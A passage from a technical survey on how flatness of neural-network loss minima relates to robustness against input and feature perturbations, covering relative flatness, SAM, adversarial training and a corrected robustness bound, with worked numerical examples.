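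Feng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving every example its own weight change. They pair each test example with the nearest training example of the same class, then compute the weight change that would make the training example's loss equal the test example's. The results form a cloud of weight settings around the trained weights. The gap between test and training loss splits into contributions from different directions in weight space. Along each direction, the contribution grows with the spread of the cloud and with the spread of the individual examples' loss slopes, which closely tracks the Hessian eigenvalue. The total spread of the cloud also grows with the norm of the weights, so curvature alone cannot determine the gap.

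### Feature robustness and relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues instead restrict attention to feature changes that a single weight change can reproduce. Every example shares one matrix $A$ of norm at most 1, meaning that multiplication by $A$ never lengthens a vector. A scale $\alpha$ between 0 and a small number $\xi$ sets the size of the perturbation, so each feature vector moves by at most $\xi$ times its own length. They call a network feature robust for $A$ if the average loss changes by no more than a stated tolerance at every such scale. If the labels stay the same, the identity gives

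$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g(w(h_i+\alpha Ah_i)),y_i\big)=L(w+\alpha wA).$$

Feature robustness is therefore flatness of the average loss along the direction $wA$. It is weaker than robustness at each example, because it concerns only the average.

To measure this kind of flatness, they define relative flatness:

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,t}\,(w_s\cdot w_t)\,\operatorname{tr}(H_{st}).$$

Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of the weights, and $H_{st}$ is the block of the Hessian that pairs the weights in row $s$ with those in row $t$. A low $\kappa$ means a flat minimum, despite the name. With a single row, $\kappa$ is $\|w\|^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$. Multiplying the layer's weights by 10 and compensating in another layer makes the products of rows 100 times larger and the second derivatives 100 times smaller, so $\kappa$ stays the same. In the toy classifier with one pixel, the two versions have curvatures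 of 4.5 and 0.045 in the final weight, but $\kappa$ is 0.41 for both.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the squared norm of a whole layer by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of that layer's Hessian. Rescaling whole layers does not change this measure, but rescaling a single neuron can. Rescaling a single neuron does not change the newer $\kappa$ either, unless that neuron produces one of the features $h$. To handle the neurons that do, Petzka and colleagues first rescale each feature by its variance over the training set.

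Their main theorem connects $\kappa$ to feature robustness under three conditions. The weights are at a local minimum of the average loss, the correct labels do not change anywhere within the perturbation radius, and the result averages over all orthogonal matrices $A$, which are rotations and reflections. With $M$ features, the average rise in loss is then at most

$$\frac{\xi^2}{2M}\,\kappa+O(\xi^3).$$

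The proof expands $L(w+\alpha wA)$ around the minimum. The gradient term is zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_{s,t}(w_sA)\,H_{st}\,(w_tA)^{\top}.$$

A random orthogonal matrix is equally likely to turn a row of $w$ towards any direction, and it preserves the products $w_s\cdot w_t$. Averaging over these matrices therefore weights the curvature in all $M$ directions equally, so each term averages to $(w_s\cdot w_t)\operatorname{tr}(H_{st})/M$. For $\xi=0.1$, $M=512$ and $\kappa=100$, the average loss rises by only about 0.001.

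Because $A$ is a random orthogonal matrix, $Ah_i$ has the same length as $h_i$ and points in a uniformly random direction. All the examples share $A$, but averaging the total loss over $A$ still gives the same result as adding independent random noise to each example's features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This argument fails for worst-case perturbations, because the maximum of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the maxima. The theorem therefore covers random noise in the hidden features, which typically raises the loss far less than an attack of the same size.

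Averaging also makes the first condition less important than it looks. $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely, so their linear effects cancel even away from a minimum. The condition matters more in a worst-case version that Petzka and colleagues also prove. For any single $A$ of norm at most 1, and a layer with $K$ rows, the rise is at most

$$\frac{\xi^2K}{2}\sum_{s}\|w_s\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H_{ss})+O(\xi^3),$$

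where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of a block. The helpful factor $1/M$ has gone. The bound still uses one $A$ for all examples, so robustness certificates for single inputs need a further argument.

The condition on labels matters because, if the correct label probabilities vary smoothly with the features, their change can add a term proportional to $\xi$, while flatness contributes only at order $\xi^2$. Petzka and colleagues tested this with synthetic data made of four clusters, two per class, at varying distances from each other. The further apart the clusters were, the more strongly relative flatness correlated with the gap between test and training loss. When labels changed over short distances, there was no correlation. The condition is reasonable for image classification, since adversarial examples also presuppose that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged,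 but it is much less reasonable for regression.

Petzka and colleagues also bound the generalisation gap, and their bound shrinks with the number of examples as $n^{-2/(4+M)}$. With $M = 512$ features and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, this factor is 0.96, so the data hardly tighten the bound. Their measurements are more persuasive. Across 110 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated with the gap more strongly than the Hessian trace, the weight norm and two other measures did.

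### From the weight gradient to the input gradient

The split can also come before the first layer, where the features are the input itself. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, compare gradients there. Let $W_1$ be the first layer's weights, let the network have a single output $f$, and let $b$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$. By the chain rule,

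$$\nabla_{W_1}f=b\,x^{\top},\qquad \nabla_x f=W_1^{\top}b .$$

The first gradient has length $\|b\|\,\|x\|$, and the second has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|b\|$. Eliminating $\|b\|$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\| .$$

If $\|W_1\|=2$, $\|x\|=20$ and the weight gradient has length 5, the input gradient has length at most 0.5. The inequality holds at every non-zero input, whether or not the network is at a minimum. However, it limits how fast the output changes, whereas flatness is a property of the loss.

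To connect the two, Ma and Ying assume a squared loss and interpolation, which means that the network fits every training example exactly. The Hessian of $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ in the weights is

$$\nabla_w f\,\nabla_w f^{\top}+(f-y)\,\nabla_w^2 f .$$

Interpolation makes $f-y$ zero, so only the first term survives, and its trace is $\|\nabla_w f\|^2$. Averaging over the examples and inserting the inequality above gives

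$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

The trace sums squared gradients, so steep slopes at two examples cannot cancel, even if they point in opposite directions. A property of the average loss can therefore limit the slope at individual inputs, but only loosely. A single squared gradient can be $n$ times the average, so with 50,000 examples, one gradient can be about 224 times the root-mean-square length. Ma and Ying reduce this dependence on $n$ by using higher powers of the gradients, which stochastic gradient descent keeps small at minima where it is sufficiently stable. Higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen the effect.

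The argument is weaker for cross-entropy. In the two-class case, the first term of the Hessian gains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so at $p=0.999$ the same trace permits an output gradient about 32 times as large. The loss also never reaches zero at finite weights, so the second term does not vanish exactly. A confident classifier can therefore be at a flat minimum even if its output changes steeply with the input.

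A large $\|W_1\|$ also weakens the bound, and rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make $\|W_1\|$ large. Ma and Ying argue that gradient descent keeps the sizes of neighbouring layers roughly balanced. In a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, the norm of $W_1$ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000.

### Equal radii, unequal effects

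A linear classifier shows how large a weight perturbation matches a given feature perturbation. Let $w=(3,4)$, $x=(0.6,0.8)$ and $y=+1$, with loss $\ln(1+e^{-yw\cdot x})$. The margin is $y\,w\cdot x=1.8+3.2=5$, and the classifier is correct as long as the margin is positive.

An input perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w\cdot\delta$. Within radius $\epsilon$, the worst choice points against $w$ and lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|$. A weight perturbation changes the margin by $v\cdot x$, and the worst choice within radius $\rho$ lowers it by $\rho\|x\|$. Since $\|w\|=5$ and $\|x\|=1$, a radius of 0.1 cuts the margin to 4.5 when it applies to the input but only to 4.9 when it applies to the weights. Doubling $w$ changes the comparison:

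| Weights | Margin | After input attack, radius 0.1 | After weight attack, radius 0.1 | Input radius that removes the margin | Weight radius that removes the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1 | 5 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 1 | 10 |

Both classifiers make the same predictions and need the same input perturbation to fail. The second tolerates twice the weight perturbation, so a fixed weight radius makes it look more stable against input attacks than it is. The change in loss is also misleading. Under the input attack, the loss rises by 0.004 for the first classifier and by 0.00008 for the second, only because the second is more confident.

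Converting the input radius into a weight radius removes the discrepancy. An input radius of 0.1 matches a weight radius of $0.1\,\|w\|/\|x\|$, which is 0.5 before the weights are doubled and 1 after. These weight perturbations reduce the margins to 4.5 and 9.0, exactly as the input attack does. A weight radius proportional to $\|w\|$ scales this way automatically, which is a good reason to include the size of the weights in a flatness measure.

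### One weight perturbation for a hundred examples

Matching the radii does not settle the matter once there are more examples. Take $n$ examples with signed inputs $e_i=y_ix_i$ that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and suppose that all have the same loss. Their probabilities $p$ of the correct class are then equal too, and the gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla L(w)=-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i .$$

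The sum of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt n$. SAM's ascent step, which rescales the gradient to length $\rho$, is therefore

$$v=-\frac{\rho}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i,\qquad e_i\cdot v=-\frac{\rho}{\sqrt n}.$$

The shared step lowers each margin by $\rho/\sqrt n$ because its length is spread across $n$ perpendicular directions. A perturbation chosen for example $i$ alone would be $-\rho e_i$ and would lower that example's margin by the full $\rho$.

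With 100 such examples and weights $w=5\sum_i e_i$, every margin is 5 and $\|w\|=50$. An input radius of 0.1 then corresponds to a weight radius of 5.

| Perturbation | Radius | Margin left at each example |
|---|---|---|
| Input, chosen separately for each example | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weights, chosen separately for each example | 5 | 0 |
| Weights, one gradient step shared by all | 5 | 4.5 |
| Weights, one gradient step shared by all | 0.1 | 4.99 |

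At the matched radius, the separate input attacks reduce every margin to zero, while the shared weight step leaves nine tenths of each. One gradient step does not find the exact worst case at a radius as large as 5. Directing almost the whole weight change against a single example would raise the average loss by about 0.007, more than the gradient step does, but the input attacks raise it by 0.69, almost a hundred times as much. Real images are not perpendicular, and the gap between shared and separate perturbations is smaller when many examples have similar weight gradients.

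### Slopes that cancel in the average

At a minimum of the average loss, the examples' weight gradients add up to zero, so applying the same small weight perturbation to every example raises the average loss only through curvature, in proportion to $\rho^2$. Individual examples can still have nonzero gradients, and an attack on one input follows that example's gradient, so it raises that example's loss in proportion to $\epsilon$.

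Consider four pictures that all have the single feature $h=1$. Three have the label $+1$ and one, by mistake, has the label $-1$. The best classifier assigns $+1$ a probability of 0.75, which requires a weight of $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The weight gradients are $-0.25$ for each correctly labelled picture and $+0.75$ for the other, and their sum is zero. The worst perturbations of size 0.1 have the following effects:

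| Perturbation | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| One weight change shared by all four pictures | 0.001 |
| A separate weight change for each picture | 0.038 |
| A separate feature change for each picture | 0.042 |

Reducing the perturbation size to 0.01 makes the first number about 100 times smaller, but the other two only about ten times smaller. Nearly all of the difference comes from sharing the perturbation, and little comes from perturbing weights instead of features.

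Zhang and colleagues find the same difference in order when they compare SAM and adversarial training in a linear model. One strong input variable agrees with the label most of the time, and an attack cannot flip its sign. Many weak variables lean towards the label by a small amount $\eta$ on average. Robustness depends on how much weight the classifier gives the strong variable relative to the weak ones. Adversarial training with radius $\epsilon<\eta$ multiplies this relative weight by

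$$\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}=1+\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}+\dots,$$

while SAM with a small radius $\rho$ multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$. For $\eta=0.2$ and a radius of 0.01, adversarial training raises it by 5.3% and SAM by 0.007%. SAM would need a radius of about 0.28 to match. The exact ratio depends on the scale of the weights, since doubling them leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged, but the change of scale does not turn a quadratic effect into a linear one.

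If the network fits every example exactly under a squared loss, the loss gradient is also zero on each example. An input attack then raises the loss on example $i$ by about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2$. Ma and Ying's inequality bounds the average of this increase by the trace of the Hessian, so flatness does limit the effect of small attacks chosen separately for each example.

Cross-entropy only partly approximates this case. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) treats flatness as approximately the same as robustness to perturbations of hidden features and weights, but only for well-trained models. The restriction makes sense because a confident correct prediction has a small loss gradient. With two classes, the loss's input gradient is $1-p$ times as large as the logit's, where $p$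 is the predicted probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.001 at $p=0.999$ but grows to 0.5 as an attack brings $p$ down to 0.5. A small gradient at the original image may therefore be a poor guide to the loss further away.

### A separate weight perturbation for each example

An objective between SAM and adversarial training gives each example its own weight perturbation, which is m-sharpness with groups of one. The loss then rises at least as much as it does under a shared perturbation of the same radius. With matched radii, it also rises at least as much as it does under separate feature attacks, because a weight change can reproduce each attack. Stability to separate weight perturbations therefore implies stability to shared weight perturbations and to separate feature attacks.

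It also takes a lot of computation, because each example needs its own copy of the perturbed weights and its own pair of gradient computations. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) approximates the result with one shared perturbation. The method gives more influence over this perturbation to the examples whose gradients change fastest, and it estimates that rate of change from three extra evaluations of the loss. This took 18% more computation than SAM on average and gave better results on language tasks. The derivation assumes that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient.

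Separate weight perturbations still do not train a network in the same way as input attacks. In the linear classifier, the two training losses for example $i$ are

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(y_iw\cdot x_i-\rho\|x_i\|)}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(y_iw\cdot x_i-\epsilon\|w\|)}\big).$$

The first subtracts a fixed amount from the margin, which training can offset by enlarging $w$. The second subtracts an amount that grows with $w$, so enlarging $w$ does not help an example whose margin is below $\epsilon\|w\|$, and training has to improve the direction of $w$ instead.

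The fixed subtraction changes how much each example influences training. For unit inputs and $\rho=0.18$, it increases the gradient by 19% for an example with margin 3 and by less than 1% for one with margin −3. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) observes this shift towards low-loss examples in linear models, where larger radii also gave higher test accuracy with noisy labels and early stopping. Mislabelled examples tend to have high losses, so the shift reduces their relative influence.

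In a deep network, perturbing the weights also changes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In a linear model, this gradient is just the input, so the perturbation doesn't affect it. The same paper applies the perturbation to each part of the update separately. Perturbing only the factor that sets each example's influence did not reproduce the full method's performance, but perturbing only the output gradient came close.

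## What a flat minimum guarantees about nearby inputs

Any attack on a single example's hidden features can be reproduced by some change to the weights. Walter and colleagues use this fact to derive a robustness guarantee, which limits how much the loss can rise when the input changes, based on flatness measured in the last layer at each example. They also examine how flatness changes along the path of an attack. An earlier version, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), already contained a first bound and the main experimental finding. The 2026 version, published at ICLR, concludes more precisely that flatness gives local but not global robustness. The experiments hold up well, but the bound does not hold as stated. Opazo (2026) gives a counterexample and a corrected bound in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*.

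### Sharpness in the last layer

Relative flatness, the measure that Petzka and colleagues introduced, combines curvature with the size of the weights. Walter and colleagues use a simpler quantity that is never smaller, and call it relative sharpness because high values mean a sharp loss:

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}=\|w\|^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

Here $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in the last layer, and $H$ is the Hessian of one example's loss with respect to those weights. With softmax and cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss in the score of class $j$ is $p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that class. Each score is a weighted sum of the features $h$, so the second derivative in the weight that multiplies feature $i$ is $p_j(1-p_j)h_i^2$. Adding these up over all $K$ classes and all features gives

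$$\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}=\|w\|^2\;\|h\|^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j(1-p_j).$$

The last factor falls as the network becomes more confident. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if all are equally likely, 0.5 if two classes each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.002 if one class has a probability of 0.999 and another has the rest.

The analysis focuses on the last layer, but it extends to earlier layers in ReLU networks. ReLU layers are piecewise linear and add no curvature, so the curvature within each earlier layer comes from the output and passes backwards through the weights. If it vanishes at the output, it also vanishes within every earlier layer. Measurements on the four preceding layers of a wide residual network, using 500 images, showed the same pattern as the last layer. The argument does not cover transformers, because attention can add curvature.

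### From sharpness to an input radius

Suppose an attack moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. The features then move by at most $L_\varphi\epsilon$, where $L_\varphi$ is again the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. If the feature vector has a length of at least $r$, this is at most a fraction $\alpha=L_\varphi\epsilon/r$ of that length. A rotation $A$ and a suitable scale can produce any such movement, so the attack has the same effect as changing the last layer's weights by at most $\alpha wA$. A Taylor expansion in the weights then limits the rise in loss to

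$$\alpha\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w\ell\|+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}+R ,$$

where $R$ stands for the higher-order terms. The middle term uses the fact that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum cannot exceed its trace.

Walter and colleagues then assume that the weights are at a minimum, drop the gradient term, and bound $R$ using the third derivatives of the loss. For inputs of length at most 1 and $M$ hidden features, they obtain

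$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\ell(f(x),y)\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon^2L_\varphi^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}+\frac{\epsilon^3L_\varphi^6KM}{24\,r^3}.$$

The guarantee depends on every assumption. Without a limit on $L_\varphi$, a tiny change to the input could move the features arbitrarily far, and without a minimum length $r$, even a small movement of the features could be large relative to $h$. The problematic assumption is that the weights are at a minimum.

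The sharpness term dominates the right-hand side of the bound only at very small radii. With ten classes, 512 features, $L_\varphi=2$, $r=1$ and $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}=5$, the cubic term exceeds the sharpness term once $\epsilon$ passes 0.0007. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee, and it is better read as a claim about which quantities matter.

Inverting the inequality gives a radius within which the loss rises by at most a tolerance $c$. When the sharpness term dominates, this radius is $(r/L_\varphi)\sqrt{2c/\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}}$, so dividing $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ by four doubles the radius. The October 2025 preprint has a cube root here, which does not follow from its inequality. As $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ goes to zero, the cubic term dominates and the radius approaches $(r/L_\varphi^2)\,(24c/KM)^{1/3}$. According to Opazo, the conference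 version also requires high confidence at the example, a condition missing from the preprint's propositions.

### Flattening a network without retraining it

To vary sharpness on its own, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$, which changes the network's confidence but none of its predicted labels. For a confidently classified image, $\|w\|^2$ grows only as $s^2$ while the confidence factor shrinks exponentially, so increasing $s$ flattens the loss.

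They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the main experiment, which used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD moved each test image by 0.001 in Euclidean distance per step for 25 steps. This is a very weak attack, and the network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly afterwards. They then measured the loss along these paths with $s$ between 0.25 and 50. The loss rose less as $s$ increased, and for the largest values the rise was close to zero on most images. On one path shown in detail, the loss at $s=0.5$ climbed from the first step, while at $s=50$ it stayed almost constant until a "take-off point" and then rose sharply.

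The two-class loss $\ln(1+e^{-sz})$ has the same shape. Let $z$ be the lead of the true class's score over the other class's score before rescaling, and let an attack lower it from 10 to −5:

| Lead $z$ | Loss at $s=0.25$ | Loss at $s=1$ | Loss at $s=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.00005 | below $10^{-200}$ |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.007 | below $10^{-100}$ |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −5 | 1.50 | 5.01 | 250 |

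The region of low loss widens with $s$, but only up to the decision boundary at $z=0$, where the predicted label changes. Rescaling does not move this boundary. Both classes have a probability of one half there for every $s$, so $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ at the boundary grows as $s^2$. Increasing $s$ from 1 to 50 flattens the loss around the original image but makes it 2,500 times sharper at the boundary.

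The take-off point came at different distances for different images. Images with lower sharpness at the start had wider flat regions, though this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Images that the network classifies confidently tend to be further from the boundary, so sharpness gives some information about distance when comparing images within one network. Comparisons between networks are less reliable. When Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet, they had to attack at a radius of 0.5 instead of 0.025, and the flat regions were correspondingly wider. Yet this far more robust network was slightly sharper, with a Hessian trace of about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary one. They attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

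Rescaling can also make a network look robust when it is not, an effect called gradient masking. Under a standard ten-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 classified 0% of the test images correctly at $s=1$ and 93% at $s=100$. But every rescaled network also misclassified the adversarial examples found at $s=1$, because rescaling changes no predictions. Walter and colleagues take the attack's failure as evidence that flatness in the last layer carries over to the input. Numerical rounding is a more likely cause. With two classes, rescaling changes the length of the input gradient but not its direction, and PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so in exact arithmetic the attack would take the same steps at every $s$. It fails when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

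### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness during the standard PGD attack, keeping the weights fixed. Sharpness first rose, then dropped almost to zero while the loss kept rising. They call the flat region where the attack ends the "uncanny valley". The 2024 preprint reports the same pattern in all four architectures on CIFAR-10, where the drop began around the third step. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in a flat one.

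The closed formula explains the peak and the drop. Suppose only two classes have any appreciable probability and the attack moves it from the true class to the other:

| Probability of true class | Confidence factor | Loss | Length of the loss gradient in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.9 | 1.41 |

The confidence factor is largest at the decision boundary and falls off equally on either side. An image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.999 therefore has the same sharpness as one it misclassifies with the same confidence, if their feature vectors have the same length. No threshold on $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ can separate the two, because the formula does not include the true label. High confidence produces both the wide flat region around a correctly classified image and the flat region beyond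 the boundary.

"Flat" here means only that the curvature is low. As the last column shows, the loss on the true label is steepest where the network is confidently wrong. In the two-class case, the loss there is almost a straight line in the score, with a slope of −1, so it has hardly any curvature. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in these regions, which holds for the loss on the predicted label but not for the loss on the true label. The network's prediction is stable there, so most nearby images are also adversarial examples, but the loss on the true label can still change sharply.

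Curvature and confidence are also linked during training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found that on small image tasks, a network's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, closely tracks the sharpness of the loss. Walter and colleagues prove that the last layer's Hessian also vanishes as confidence in the true class grows under several losses other than cross-entropy, including the squared error on the probabilities. Their proof does not extend to label smoothing, which gives every class a small target probability.

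Adversarial training moves the flat region further from the image. In the 2024 preprint, wide residual networks trained at radii above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions throughout a 20-step attack with a radius of 12/255. A 50-step attack with a radius of 24/255 reached flat regions around adversarially trained networks too. In language models attacked with adversarial prompts, sharpness sometimes rose and then fell but rarely approached zero. The preprint attributes this to attacks on text being weak.

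The difference in sharpness can help detect attacks. Using a single threshold on sharpness, Walter and colleagues distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy in what they call a preliminary test. An attacker who knew the threshold could stop the attack when the confidence, and with it the sharpness, matched that of a clean image. Walter and colleagues did not test such an attack.

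### A minimum of the average keeps its slopes

Opazo objects that Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term. Their bound applies to one example at a time, so dropping the term requires the gradient to be zero at that example. At a minimum of the average loss, the examples' gradients sum to zero, but each one need not be zero. With softmax cross-entropy, no finite weights can make the gradient zero at an example with nonzero features, because more confidence in the correct class would always lower the loss further.

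A training set of three examples is enough to violate the bound. All three have the input $x=1$, which also serves as the only feature. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The average loss reaches its global minimum when the network gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, as it does with weights of 0 for class 0 and $\ln2\approx0.693$ for class 1. The loss on each class 1 example is then $\ln 1.5\approx0.4055$.

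Now move the input from 1 to 0.99. The probability of class 1 falls from 0.6667 to 0.6651 and the loss rises by 0.00232. To evaluate the bound, set $\epsilon=0.01$, $L_\varphi=1$, $r=0.99$, $K=2$ and $M=1$. The sharpness is

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}=0.693^2\times1^2\times2\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac13\approx0.214 ,$$

and the bound comes to 0.000011. The true rise is more than 210 times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the slope that the bound leaves out, because the loss changes at a rate of 0.231 per unit of $x$ and $0.231\times0.01$ is 0.00231. Turned into a certificate with a tolerance of 0.0001, the published bound declares every change of up to 0.030 safe, although a change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. Opazo notes that the example also meets the conference version's confidence condition. No reply from Walter and colleagues has come to light, but anyone can check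 the example with a pocket calculator.

The same failure can occur with larger training sets, because wherever the gradient is nonzero, any bound made only of squares and cubes of the perturbation size falls below the true rise in loss once the perturbation is small enough. Greater confidence does not help either. With two classes and a probability of $1-q$ for the correct one, the slope term is $\sqrt2\,\alpha\|w\|\|h\|\,q$ and the sharpness term is about $\alpha^2\|w\|^2\|h\|^2\,q$. Both shrink in proportion to $q$, so the slope term does not become negligible relative to the sharpness term as $q$ approaches zero.

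Putting the slope back does not fully repair the bound, because its cubic term does not depend on the size of $w$. Suppose a correctly classified image has an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$, and we multiply the last layer by $s$ as before. As $s$ grows, the slope and sharpness terms at the image go to zero and the cubic term stays fixed, so the right-hand side approaches a constant. The loss at the adversarial example grows in proportion to $s$, so the inequality must fail once $s$ is large enough. The weight change $\alpha wA$ gets longer as $w$ does, so the cubic term should contain a factor of $\|w\|^3$. The term's constants are so large for real networks that the missing factor may rarely matter numerically, but it means the radius left over as $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ goes to zero is not guaranteed.

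### Different weights for the same predictions

Opazo separately treats another defect of the sharpness measure. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of $w$ shifts all the scores equally and changes no prediction on any input. But it does change $\|w\|^2$. In the three-example problem, the weights below all define the same classifier, whose loss rises by 0.0023 when the input moves from 1 to 0.99.

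| Weights for classes 0 and 1 | $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ | Published bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|
| −0.35 and 0.35 | 0.107 | 0.0000055 |
| 0 and 0.69 | 0.214 | 0.000011 |
| 10 and 10.69 | 95 | 0.0049 |

The bound is too low by a factor of about 420 in the first row and happens to hold in the last. Because $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ varies between equivalent sets of weights, it is not a property of the classifier. This dependence alone would not make a certificate false, since a correct bound may be looser for some choices of weights than for others. The full relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues avoids the dependence because the added vector's contributions cancel. Opazo corrects the simpler measure by first subtracting the average row of the weight matrix from every row, which gives the lowest value among equivalent sets of weights.

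The distortion is modest in ordinary training. Across five CIFAR-10 ResNets, $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ began 10–12% above its centred value, and weight decay moved it towards that value. Setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention in statistics, doubles the measure on average.

The effect is more serious when the measure is used as a training penalty. Opazo made pairs of ResNets with identical predictions, applied a deliberately extreme shift to the weights of one so that its $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ was 100 times its centred value, and gave both networks the same single training step. After the step, the largest difference between their predicted probabilities was at least 0.99 in every pair. With the centred penalty, the two networks' predictions still agreed to about 13 decimal places.

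### A bound that includes the slope

Opazo's corrected bound works on the hidden features directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its features, and $D$ the largest distance between any two rows of $w$. For every feature perturbation $u$,

$$\ell(h+u)-\ell(h)\ \le\ \|g\|\,\|u\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|u\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is now a function of the features. The first term is the slope at the example. For the second, consider the curvature of the loss along some direction. It equals the variance, under the predicted class probabilities, of the rows' components in that direction. Those components span a range of at most $D$, and the variance of anything confined to a range $D$ is at most $D^2/4$. This limit applies along the whole path from $h$ to $h+u$, so there is no remainder to estimate and no need for a minimum or for a lower limit on the length of $h$. Adding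 a vector to every row changes neither $g$ nor $D$.

In the three-example problem, the corrected bound is 0.0023165 and the true rise is 0.0023158. Solving for the radius at a tolerance $c$ gives

$$\tau=\frac{2c}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+D^2c/2}} ,$$

which for $c=0.0001$ is 0.00043, about one seventieth of the radius that the published bound certifies.

Opazo tested whether the missing slope matters in trained networks by moving the last hidden features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets in the direction of steepest ascent, using the same 2,048 test images for each network. The last two columns are medians.

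| Movement as a share of $\lVert h\rVert$ | Cases where the loss rises by more than the sharpness term | Slope term divided by sharpness term | Corrected bound divided by actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

Even when the features move by 1% of their length, the slope contributes as much as the sharpness term. At a tolerance of 0.10, the radius computed from sharpness alone was too large in 24% of cases. The corrected bound held in every measurement, but it loosens quickly because it assumes the highest curvature the weights allow. That curvature occurs only where two classes are tied.

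The corrected guarantee no longer depends on curvature at the example. Multiplying the last layer by 50 makes the loss look almost perfectly flat at a confidently classified image, so the published bound gives a larger radius. In the corrected bound, the same rescaling multiplies $D$ by 50. Once the slope is negligible, the certified radius is about $\sqrt{8c}/D$, so it shrinks by a factor of 50. The radius should shrink for a fixed tolerance, because the loss beyond the boundary has become 50 times as high. Flatness at the example could still tighten the bound at short distances, but only if the bound also includes the slope and a remainder that grows as $D^3$.

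The input radius is $\tau/L_\varphi$, as before. If $\|g\|=0.1$, $D=2$ and $c=0.1$, the feature radius $\tau$ is 0.36. With $L_\varphi=10$, the guarantee covers input changes of Euclidean length up to 0.036, about one fiftieth of the distance an 8/255 attack can move a CIFAR-10 image. Opazo's measurements cover only the features. Walter and colleagues point out that Lipschitz constants valid for all inputs are usually too large to be informative, and that accurate local ones take too much computation for a modern network.

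## Experiments that compare input stability with weight flatness

If stability to input perturbations and flatness in weight space were the same property, training for either one would improve both. Rothen and colleagues tested this in particle physics by training one small network in several ways and measuring its curvature in input space and weight space after each. Work on image classifiers has mostly addressed narrower questions, such as whether SAM makes a network harder to attack.

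### Curvature in a Higgs classifier

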